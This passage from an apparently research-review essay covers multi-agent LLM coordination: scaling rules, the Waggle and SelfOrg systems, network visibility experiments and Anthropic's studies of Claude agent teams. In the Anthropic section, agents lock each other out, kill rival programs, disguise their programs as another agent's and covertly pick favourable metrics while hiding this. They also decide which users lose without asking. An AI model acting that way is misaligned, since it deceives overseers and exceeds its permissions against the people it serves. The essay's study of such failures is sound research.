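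The structure of the task explains much of this. To assess a company, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies its filings and a third looks at its operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, one agent can make a diorite wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only a third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

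Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They fitted a regression, which predicts performance from several factors at once. The coefficient for adding agents is 0.040, and the coefficient for its interaction with the single agent's success is −0.236. The two effects cancel when the single-agent score is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45%.

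The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases on two benchmarks. But the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The interaction also loses significance once the analysis accounts for the correlation between results from the same benchmark. The full regression predicts 37.3% of the variation in new cases, while a version with only model capability, number of tools and number of agents predicts 36.0%, so measures of how the agents coordinated added very little. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* also objects that the model does not separate task size from architecture.

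*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported its findings in January from 180 configurations. The later version added two benchmarks, and the evidence that communication overhead hurts more on tasks with many tools was no longer statistically significant.

In October, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reported an independent test of the 45% rule, using about 7,950 conversations between customer-service agents and a simulated customer. The centralised team averaged 28 percentage points below a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

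This team had a serious handicap, because its orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the tools another agent would use. The result is still consistent with *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), which found that single agents did better than multi-agent systems with the same thinking budget.

### What "17 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised ones, 5.1-fold in hybrid ones and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. They derived these figures from the tokens in execution traces to estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, so the 17.2-fold figure does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often.

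That would be impossible, because a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time on average, and a team that failed at everything would fail only 1/0.534 = 1.87 times as often. The average success rates imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, centralised teams 1.01 times and decentralised teams 0.98 times. Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If n independent agents handle separate subtasks and each errs with probability p, the chance of at least one error is at most np, so the team cannot fail more than n times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues tested teams of no more than nine agents.

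Their counts of particular errors are easier to interpret. Centralised teams overlooked a previously established fact in 8.3% of cases, decentralised teams in 11.2% and independent teams in 24.1%. They contradicted themselves in 9.1%, 11.5% and 16.8% of cases. So checking helps, and an orchestrator seems to do it slightly better than a group debate. Yet decentralised teams completed slightly more tasks overall than centralised teams (47.7% against 46.3%).

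An orchestrator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that false claims saturated quickly in teams organised around a hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. The two findings are compatible if a hub can stop errors by checking each claim but spreads them to the whole team when it passes claims on unchecked.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the studies making different comparisons. Dochkina found that self-chosen roles in a fixed order beat a coordinator's plan, while Kim and colleagues found that teams often fail to beat one agent with the same budget. Both can be true, since a Sequential team might outperform other teams on a task that one agent could do just as well. Kim and colleagues also didn't test any architecture that closely resembles Sequential. Their decentralised teams debate in rounds, which is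 closer to Broadcast.

Dochkina also expects the scope for self-organisation to grow as models improve, while Kim and colleagues expect the benefit of adding agents to shrink. These predictions could both be right, because a better model may need less direction within a team and also benefit less from working in one.

They differ more over group size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents. Going from 64 to 256 agents would multiply the turns by almost 11, whereas Dochkina's cost rose only 4.6-fold. The formula comes from small teams, including some whose agents debated, so it may not apply to agents that each contribute once. Kim and colleagues also hold the total budget fixed, so each agent gets less as the team grows. Qi and colleagues let the total grow and saw large gains on BrowseComp-Plus, where Kim and colleagues' decentralised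 teams had gained only 9.2%. Even so, the best team size may be modest. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents.

The grading method may also matter. Kim and colleagues used benchmarks with definite criteria for success, while Dochkina relied on model judges. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) shows how model judging could favour flat teams. In that study, two teams with identical roles, models and data wrote reports about 43 laptops. The only difference was that one team's manager could order a revision.

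Model judges rated the flat team's reports as more useful, but they agreed poorly about absolute scores, and two human raters split over which team's reports they preferred. The managed team used 51.5% more tokens. Both teams were almost perfect on the laptops' specifications, which the researchers could check. The managed team's first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat team's reports. When the manager demanded changes, the writer kept most of the text and added words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager helps when it can verify something and does harm when it can only offer an opinion.

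This is evidence against one kind of hierarchy, but not evidence about self-chosen roles, because both teams had assigned roles. Dochkina's comparison of Sequential with Coordinator does change who chooses the roles, but it also changes what each agent can read, so either change could account for the 14% difference. Separating the two effects would require testing a Sequential team with assigned roles.

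*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes close to such a test by keeping the protocol fixed and changing which agent is accountable for the work. The change affected results only when the protocol sent the final product through the accountable agent, and then only because a different model did the work. If role labels have so little effect of their own, Dochkina is probably right that designers need not assign them, but letting agents choose their own labels is also unlikely to explain Sequential's advantage. The more plausible cause is that each agent could read what the others had already done.

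## Local rules and limits on what agents can see

Designers can shape a group by controlling what its agents read, for example by fixing the order in which they take turns, as in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*. They can also give every agent the same rule for reacting to its neighbours, or limit whose behaviour each agent can observe, neither of which requires an organisation chart.

### One rule for every agent

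In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to act as a single rule that every agent in a group follows. The agents have no names, ranks or roles, and no information about the group's size. Each communicates only with its neighbours.

Before each move, an agent receives a short structured record called its local view. It contains the task, the agent's private evidence, a suggested action based on that evidence alone, messages from neighbours, any claim the agent has already committed to, and its remaining budget. Each message contains a claim, scored from 0 to 4 for novelty, support and conflict. Messages expire after at most eight steps. They arrive on channels with random labels that change between episodes, so an agent can reply to a neighbour but can't track that neighbour's reputation.

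The rule π turns the local view ℓ into a decision with three parts,

π(ℓ) = (a, m, Δc),

where a is an action in the task, m is any message to neighbours, and Δc is a change to the agent's own commitment. Ordinary software then checks the decision. An agent can report new evidence only if it matches what the agent has seen, and it can relay a claim only if it has received it. A relayed claim can't gain support and loses at least one step of its lifetime. Old information therefore fades, like an ant's pheromone.

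Suppose a group of agents is chasing a target on a grid, and each agent sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. One agent spots the target to the north and tells its neighbours, who relay the claim. An agent that hasn't seen the target can commit to "north" once the claim arrives on at least two channels, with total support of at least 8, no conflict, and directions that roughly agree. If enough agents do this, the group heads north without anyone ordering it to.

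This test counts the channels that report a claim, even if they all repeat the same witness. If one agent mistakenly reports a sighting with a support score of 4 and two neighbours relay it, the total is 8 and the claim passes. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the test ignores where evidence came from, and they assume in their experiments that no agent is hostile.

### Why the agents must be interchangeable

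A rule that favoured whichever message came first in the list would let an arbitrary order decide what the group does, much as a shared list order helped Bin Tareaf's agents agree on a name. To prevent this, Zou and colleagues show the model each situation twice, with the messages reordered and the labels replaced, and penalise it if the two decisions differ. For any such relabelling g, an ideal rule satisfies

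π(gℓ) = gπ(ℓ),

so new labels in the view change only the labels in the decision. Zou and colleagues prove that if the rule and the surrounding software both meet this condition, renaming the agents has no effect on the group's behaviour. The trained model comes close. Its two decisions agreed in substance in 95.2% of held-out cases, compared with 72.4% for a version that had only learned to imitate example decisions.

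Interchangeability also makes it hard for a group to choose a leader, because two agents in perfectly symmetrical positions will do the same thing unless something distinguishes them. In a test that required groups to elect a leader, they scored 0.50 out of 1. When the designers also gave each agent a private random number for breaking ties, the score rose to 0.80, and most of the gain came from networks with symmetrical starting positions.

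### Changing course after new evidence

In one run, Zou and colleagues moved the target after a group of 32 agents had settled on its location. The agents could learn of the move only from what they saw locally or heard from neighbours. Commitments to the old location fell immediately. Challenges, which are messages that contradict a claim, peaked one round later. After two rounds, more agents were committed to the new location than the old one. The burst of activity began to subside after about five rounds.

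Across 200 test settings, groups of agents with the full training dropped a refuted commitment and formed a supported new one 88.5% of the time. Groups trained only by imitation did so 80.0% of the time, and the 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 15 percentage points. The full training added consistency under relabelling and practice at predicting how an agent's local situation would change next. Consistency alone raised the success rate by 2 points, and prediction practice alone raised it by 6.

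The surrounding software mattered much more. In a separate test, the full system recovered in 36 of 40 settings. It never recovered when the researchers removed conflict handling or made commitments irreversible. Without expiry it still recovered in 33, but took almost four rounds longer. The agents' ability to reorganise therefore depended on mechanisms the designers had built in, as Ashby would have expected. But the software was not enough by itself, since a hand-written rule running in it recovered in only 14 of the 40 settings.

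### Results in larger groups

Silo-Bench has 30 tasks in which each agent holds part of the data and the group must combine the parts. The table gives success rates for four methods, each with nine rounds of communication. Agent Distillation trains the same small model on transcripts from the larger model GPT-4o, but its messages leave no lasting traces.

| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
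|---|---|---|---|
| Waggle | 86.3% | 79.0% | 58.2% |
| Agent Distillation | 79.0% | 69.0% | 43.7% |
| Hand-written local rule | 77.6% | 69.7% | 15.0% |
| Plain messages | 74.7% | 67.0% | 14.3% |

Waggle's advantage is largest with 64 agents, but on the hardest third of the tasks its success rate falls from 64.5% with 32 agents to 17.1% with 64. The exact figures are uncertain, because Waggle scored 68.5% in a second evaluation with 64 agents, ten points higher than in the first, while the hand-written rule scored almost the same in both. With 128 agents, Waggle scored 56.8%.

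Small groups may not need any of this. In a smaller test, groups of four or eight agents solved every task using plain messages and 97.9% using Waggle.

An auditor of a Waggle group has one model to examine instead of 64. The model always chooses its most likely output, so the auditor can rerun a decision from a stored local view. The structured messages are also easier to count and compare than free prose. However, the random channel labels hide which agent sent each message unless the operator keeps a list matching labels to agents. As with the naming game, testing single agents cannot replace testing the group.

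### Routing messages by contribution

Waggle's agents choose what to send, but not whom they are connected to. In SelfOrg, the system presented in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), the connections depend on what the agents have just written. Every agent first answers a question independently. A program converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then estimates how much each agent contributed and sends the strong contributors' answers to weaker ones, which revise their own. After up to three rounds in total, the program picks the answer closest to a weighted average of them all.

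The estimate approximates the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. As *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains, it considers how much an agent adds to every team it could join, instead of judging it alone. For agent n out of N,

φₙ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {n}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every possible group without agent n, |S| is the size of that group and v(S) is its value. Tastan and colleagues define v(S) as the similarity between the group's average answer and the average of all the answers. The number of groups doubles with each extra agent, so SelfOrg uses a shortcut,

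ψₙ = cos(rₙ, r_avg),

where rₙ is agent n's answer as a vector and r_avg is the average. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose agents A, B and C give answers with the vectors (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, 0.8). The average is about (0.85, 0.36), and the agents' scores, which measure similarity to that average, are 0.92 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.86 for C. The program connects two agents only if the similarity between their answers is at least 0.5, and all three pairs meet this threshold. B has the highest score, so it leads, A reads B's answer, and C reads both. The full formula gives Shapley values of 0.33 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.31 for C, so the shortcut ranks the agents correctly here.

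But the score measures agreement, not correctness. If A and B had made the same mistake and C were right, the scores would be identical and the mistake would be passed to C. SelfOrg relies on wrong agents giving different answers from one another. If each agent is right with probability p, two agents are both right with probability p². They share a wrong answer with probability Σpₖ², where pₖ is the probability of wrong answer k. Tastan and colleagues show that two agents are more likely to agree on the right answer than on a wrong one if no wrong answer has a probability above p²/(1 − p).

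They checked the distribution of answers on 21 questions, with 100 runs each, and 20 of the questions meet this condition. On the other one, the model gave the right answer 23% of the time and its most common wrong answer 21% of the time. The dangerous case is a wrong answer that is more common than the right one. None of the 21 questions had one, but agents that run on the same model may well share a misconception.

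SelfOrg helped weak models most. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it averaged 45.1% across seven tests, compared with 41.2% for a single agent and between 18.9% and 37.8% for five other multi-agent systems. With Llama-3.3-70B, it averaged 70.2% across eight tests, compared with 68.5% for one agent that reasoned step by step. Part of the gain comes from collecting several answers. On a mathematics test, Qwen scored 49.2% alone, 50.2% with self-consistency (taking the most common of several answers) and 52.4% with SelfOrg.

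When Tastan and colleagues combined four different models, SelfOrg scored 66.1% on algebra questions, better than picking one of the models at random (53.9%) but much worse than always using the best one (76.4%). Pappu and colleagues also found that teams did worse than their best member. The agents also had job titles such as mathematician or economist, but changing which agent had which title made almost no difference.

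SelfOrg makes it unusually easy to audit whose text reached whom, because an auditor can recompute every score from the stored answers and the program that produced the vectors. Comparing an agent's answers before and after it read a message gives some evidence of influence, although the agent might have changed its answer anyway.

### How much agents should see

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) kept the agents and their incentives the same and changed only what they could observe. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played six games for 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result, such as "too high". Each added link let one agent see another's past actions, but not payoffs. The agents could not send messages.

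Ten agents have 90 possible links between them. The table shows the group's total welfare with no links and with all 90, averaged over 12 runs. Later rounds count slightly less toward the total.

| Game | What the group needs to do | No links | All links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Try an unknown option that is better than the safe one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing | Pick numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
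| Stag hunt | All choose the stag, which fails if anyone doesn't | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | Contribute tokens, although each agent gains by keeping them | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | Contribute enough to unlock a shared reward | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| El Farol | Go to a bar, but with fewer than seven of the ten agents | 192 | 125 |

More information tended to help in the first two games and hurt in the last three. The stag hunt showed no significant trend. Ilami and Heydari attribute this pattern to agents imitating the actions they see, which spreads whatever the agents are already doing and helps only if that behaviour is good for the group.

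In the public-goods game, each token an agent contributes returns half a token to that agent and five to the group as a whole. The welfare figures imply that agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens per round when they could not see one another, but only about 6 when they could see everyone. In the bar game, the fully informed group scored slightly less than the 128 it would have scored if everyone had stayed at home every night.

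Adding links had an uneven effect, however. In the threshold game, welfare fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70 and then dropped again. An operator therefore can't assume that revealing slightly less to agents will always improve welfare slightly.

The pattern across games is suggestive, but with only three games of each kind, chance alone would separate them this neatly one time in 20. Ilami and Heydari also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could make a difference, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to ordinary tasks. They tested only one small model from 2024. Agents using a more capable model might recognise that everyone gains from contributing, in which case visibility could spread cooperation instead.

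### Who watches whom

Ilami and Heydari next compared four networks, each with 40 links. In the hub network, a few agents had many links. In the regular network, every agent had the same number. The expander connected the whole group closely, and the barbell had two tight clusters joined by a bridge.

The arrangement made little difference in the first three games. In the other three, the hub did best and the barbell worst. Welfare with the barbell was 30% lower than with the hub in the public-goods game, 33% lower in the bar game and 13% lower in the threshold game. In the bar and threshold games, though, the regular network did almost as badly as the barbell, and the difference between them was within the margin of error.

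This is surprising, because a bottleneck should contain harmful behaviour if it simply spreads along links. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster instead develops the behaviour on its own and gets too little correction from the rest of the group. Models of human cooperation often predict the reverse, since clusters can protect cooperators from free riders. In those models, however, successful strategies replace unsuccessful ones, while the language-model agents mostly react to what they have just seen. The experiment compared only four networks, which differed in several ways at once, so it can't establish which feature caused the harm.

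### Fast sharing and early agreement

Seeing more of each other's results can also make a group of agents less accurate, even when every agent wants the right answer. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) simulates scientists choosing between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses the treatment that currently seems better and shares the results with neighbours. If the new treatment does badly at first by chance and everyone sees those results, everyone may abandon it, leaving no new data to correct the mistake. Scientists arranged in a ring, each hearing from only two others, took longer to agree but were right more often than scientists who all heard from each other.

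Agents that read each other's results can all abandon a better method because of one agent's bad luck. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time, an old one works 50% of the time, and agents give up on the new one after three failures in a row. If one agent tries it three times and posts the results, there is a 6.4% chance (0.4³) that all three attempts fail and every reader gives up too. If three agents each make three attempts before reading anything, the chance that they all give up is about 0.03%, but this takes six extra attempts.

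David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their simulated agents searched for solutions to a complex problem and copied better ones from their neighbours. When information spread quickly, groups improved faster at first but ended up with worse solutions, because copying had removed the variety needed for further progress.

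*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes supporting evidence from real science, in a study of published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from centralised communities, in which a few scientists worked on several of the papers, were much less likely to replicate. These communities tended to rely on the same literature and methods, so their experiments were not independent.

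But slower sharing isn't always better. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's model under other conditions and found that slower sharing helped mainly on hard problems, where the two options are close and data are scarce. Mason and Watts (*Collaborative Learning in Networks*, 2012) had groups of people search for good solutions together, and the groups that shared information faster did better.

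In Ilami and Heydari's bandit game, the unknown option gives the same reward every time, so one try reveals its value and bad luck can't mislead anyone. More information therefore looks safer in this game than it would in a noisy search, and the result may not hold for AI agents.

What agents share probably matters as well. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) discusses a model in which people state opinions and feel pressure to conform. The stated opinions were especially uninformative in star networks, where everyone is linked to one central person. By contrast, Ilami and Heydari's hub, whose agents saw actions instead of opinions, produced good results.

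Waggle and SelfOrg both preserve some independence among their agents. Waggle's agents have few neighbours, and their messages expire. SelfOrg's agents answer once before they read anything, though its scoring then favours the majority. A designer can also delay sharing, for example until periodic conferences.

### Finding influence in the logs

When an operator controls visibility, an auditor can start with a list of who could see whom. This shows which agents could have copied one another, but not which did. Ilami and Heydari tested for copying with a regression,

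Δaᵢ = α + b_obs·ā_obs + b_non·ā_non + b_own·aᵢ + ε,

where Δaᵢ is the change in agent i's action from one round to the next. The averages ā_obs and ā_non are the previous actions of the agents it could and could not see, and aᵢ is its own previous action. The constant α and the error ε cover the rest. If agents copy those they watch, b_obs should be positive and larger than b_non.

In the sum-guessing game, the coefficient was 0.49 for visible agents (b_obs) and 0.14 for the others (b_non), so agents moved towards everyone's earlier guesses but much more towards those they could see. The bar game results are harder to interpret. The coefficients were −0.10 for visible agents and −0.46 for the others. Ilami and Heydari take the −0.10 as a sign that agents avoided doing what their visible peers had done. The stronger negative effect for the others probably reflects the attendance count, which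 every agent received whether or not it had any links.

An auditor who has no list of the links between agents could use the method in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which tests from behaviour alone whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. The method is meant to distinguish real coordination from actions that are only correlated over time.

The regression could also hint at a hidden channel. If agents respond strongly to peers they supposedly can't see, they may be communicating in a way the operator hasn't recorded. This would not be proof, because a public signal can produce the same pattern, as it does in the bar game.

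## What teams of Claude agents did with a shared workspace

Ilami and Heydari's agents could watch one another but not talk, and Waggle's could send only short structured claims. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes groups of agents with much more freedom. The agents had their own computers and, in some experiments, hours to work and a forum for discussion. Sonnet, Opus and Mythos are lines of Claude models, and all the agents in a group ran on the same one.

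### Forty-five agents and a forum

In the first experiment, 45 agents had the same prompt and access to a shared forum, and each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). Their task was to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and to review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on a part of the code that the researchers had chosen.

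The agents in the forum group built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned these specialities. The table shows how many flaws each method found. The last two figures for Opus 4.8 come from a reader's summary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*.

| Model | Forum group | Independent agents | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
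| Mythos Preview | 266 | 21 | 12 |
| Opus 4.8 | 41 | 14 | 3 |

The first row exaggerates the benefit of the forum. The Mythos group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, or about 102,000 and 310,000 tokens per flaw respectively. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage may therefore have come from choosing where to search, which agents could also do without a forum. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

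Anthropic does not report how often reviewing agents approved a finding that the arbiter then rejected, so it is unclear how carefully the agents checked one another's claims. Mistakes in review also did little damage here, because no agent had to build on another's finding.

### Twelve hours to build a game

Agents depend on each other more when they build software together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to make a text-based fantasy game in twelve hours, using a forum and a shared code repository. One prompt told the agents only to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as programming, art direction and testing. A third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

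All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling interfaces. The agents organised themselves differently depending on the model used, while the choice of prompt made little difference.

An agent offers a change to the shared code as a pull request, which the group can merge or leave. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 groups opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 groups opened 980, but both merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 groups merged a large share while working on the same files.

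Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. If w_f is the share of file f that an agent wrote, its score is

s = Σ_f w_f(1 − w_f) / Σ_f w_f.

An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores 0.09/1.1 = 0.08, so one small edit elsewhere does not make it look collaborative. An agent that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5. An agent that wrote a tenth of each of several files scores 0.9, so a high score may reflect minor edits rather than close teamwork.

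Keeping to separate files is a form of self-organisation that avoids conflicts with little effort. It also means that agents rarely have to examine one another's work, so a low conflict rate is poor evidence that they can do so.

The game was also an unusually hard test. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes 16 Opus 4.6 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in a shared codebase with minimal supervision. They had two weeks and about $20,000 of computing, and checking whether a compiler works is much easier than checking whether a game is fun. Opus 4.6's failure to merge code in the game therefore doesn't mean that it can't share a codebase.

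### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In the third experiment, three agents had to rewrite the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server), one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

Agents running on every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, although the other agents were only following their own instructions. They locked one another's accounts, shut down rival programs and in some cases disguised their own programs as another agent's.

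Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a resolution. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though some truces came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed its actions. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

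The agents had no forum, so they made peace through the workspace. They left apologies and explanations in text files and in the notes attached to code changes, removed their hostile programs, and asked for a person to decide. This is stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in a shared environment, and it worked once the agents read the traces as signs of a conflicting task instead of an attack.

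In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest over which language performed best. The Rust agent proposed measures on which it expected to win, and warned itself in its private reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two accepted the result and gave up their tasks. An auditor with only the shared files would probably have seen a fair contest that the other two lost graciously. The disguised programs would also have made it hard to tell which agent did what.

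*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for. The problem is that the agents chose who would lose without asking, not that somebody lost, which was unavoidable because only one version could replace the backend. The critique also points out that the researchers staged the conflict and gave the agents the permissions they fought with, so the 98% can't be used to predict how often real conflicts end peacefully.

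Agents can also get in each other's way even when their tasks are compatible. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on separate requests that clashed in the code but had a joint solution. A single Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62% of the time. Two agents working simultaneously and unaware of each other succeeded 16% of the time. Telling agents about their peer did not help significantly, and a message channel recovered only a little of the loss. Agents with the channel usually discussed the right subject, but some read messages too late or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. Pairs that took turns succeeded about half the time, which fits the good results of Dochkina's Sequential protocol.

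### Trust in agreement

Two of Anthropic's smaller experiments tested how agents judge what others tell them. In one, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a set rate, and the reports overlapped enough for the agent to detect this. As that rate increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to about 62%.

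Agreement between scouts was useful here because only one of them lied. Anthropic's comparison rule drops a scout once two others contradict it, so two scouts telling the same lie could discredit an honest one. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* suggests repeating the test with 30 to 50 sources, some of which collude.

The other experiment used a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and facts that only one member knows favour the right one. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four agents discussed two options and voted. Mythos 5 groups were right about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

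Anthropic concludes that every model tested "abstractly understands" that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but that models lack a disposition to act on this without prompting. The first half is correct as a matter of probability, and it matters most for agents that share a model. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are right with probability

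0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%.

If the agents always give the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 70%. If they behave as one agent half the time and independently otherwise, the probability rises to 76%.

Claude agents often behave alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop", without exchanging any information.

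Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they usually choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. The overlap is greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

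Agreement can still be informative when the models come from different families. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four such models were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems.

### Why groups miss what one member knows

Anthropic's experiments do not establish why groups fail. An agent may never mention its decisive fact, or the others may hear it and side with the majority anyway. Anthropic describes no version in which agents received a reminder about consensus, so the claim that prompting would provide what the groups lack remains untested.

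Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tried to separate these explanations. In one of their tasks, four agents decide where to send people in an emergency. One option depends on a bridge, another depends on a tunnel, and a third is a hill. One agent knows that the river is nearly up to the bridge, another that a dam is about to release more water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out every option except the hill, which looks like the worst choice based on the information all four agents share.

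Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the main problem seems to be that they don't disclose them.

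This does not fully rule out trust in agreement as a cause. Forced disclosure makes agents share facts before a majority forms, whereas in an ordinary discussion early agreement might stop them from mentioning what they know. Li and colleagues also told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent, and accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. But the same change cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, so early agreement can't be the whole explanation for every model.

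*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this more directly by showing 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers had all given. The models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The rate was 16.4% when the model and its peers were in the same arbitrarily assigned colour group, and 4.2% when the peers were in the other group. Colour has no bearing on who is right, so the models were not simply weighing evidence. Without colour groups, asking the models to reason first halved the rate from 13.3% to 6.7%.

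Agents may also keep quiet to fit in, even when the majority has not persuaded them. Bito et al. (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, distinguish this from conforming because others may know better. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a group policy. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the objectors' public positions were neutral or favourable. Without the prompt's cues to conform, the share was still 52% to 92%. Because the researcher assigned these beliefs, the agents may have been acting out a familiar kind of meeting.

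*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) notes that following a majority can be reasonable for an agent that sees only other agents' reports and has no source to check. In the hidden-profile groups, by contrast, each agent holds a fact of its own, so their failures are better evidence that agents don't share useful information than that they believe whatever most of the group believes.

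### Testing whether a group is more than its members

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, by Christoph Riedl, tests for coordination with a sum-guessing game like Ilami and Heydari's. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50 without seeing one another's guesses or knowing the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether their total was above or below a hidden target.

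Suppose the target is 256. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, and if all guess 26, it is 260. Identical agents will go back and forth between these guesses forever. The group can succeed if six agents guess 26 and four guess 25, so its members have to behave differently from one another.

The test begins by converting each guess into its deviation from an equal share of the target. With a target of 256, a guess of 30 becomes 30 − 25.6 = 4.4. The sum of the deviations is the group's error. A program then sorts all the values into two categories, low and high, and calculates mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One of Riedl's measures is

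S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),

where V_t is the group's error in round t and X_{k,t} is agent k's deviation. S is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' separate predictions added together. But if ten agents carry the same information, the sum counts it ten times, and S can be negative even in a group that coordinates.

Riedl therefore uses a second measure, which is the synergy between pairs of agents. Synergy is information that two sources give only together. For example, you need to see both of two coin tosses to know whether they match. Riedl calculates how much of a pair's next joint move is predictable only from both agents' current moves. A third measure is how well the behaviour of three agents together predicts the group's next error, which shows whether that behaviour is related to the task.

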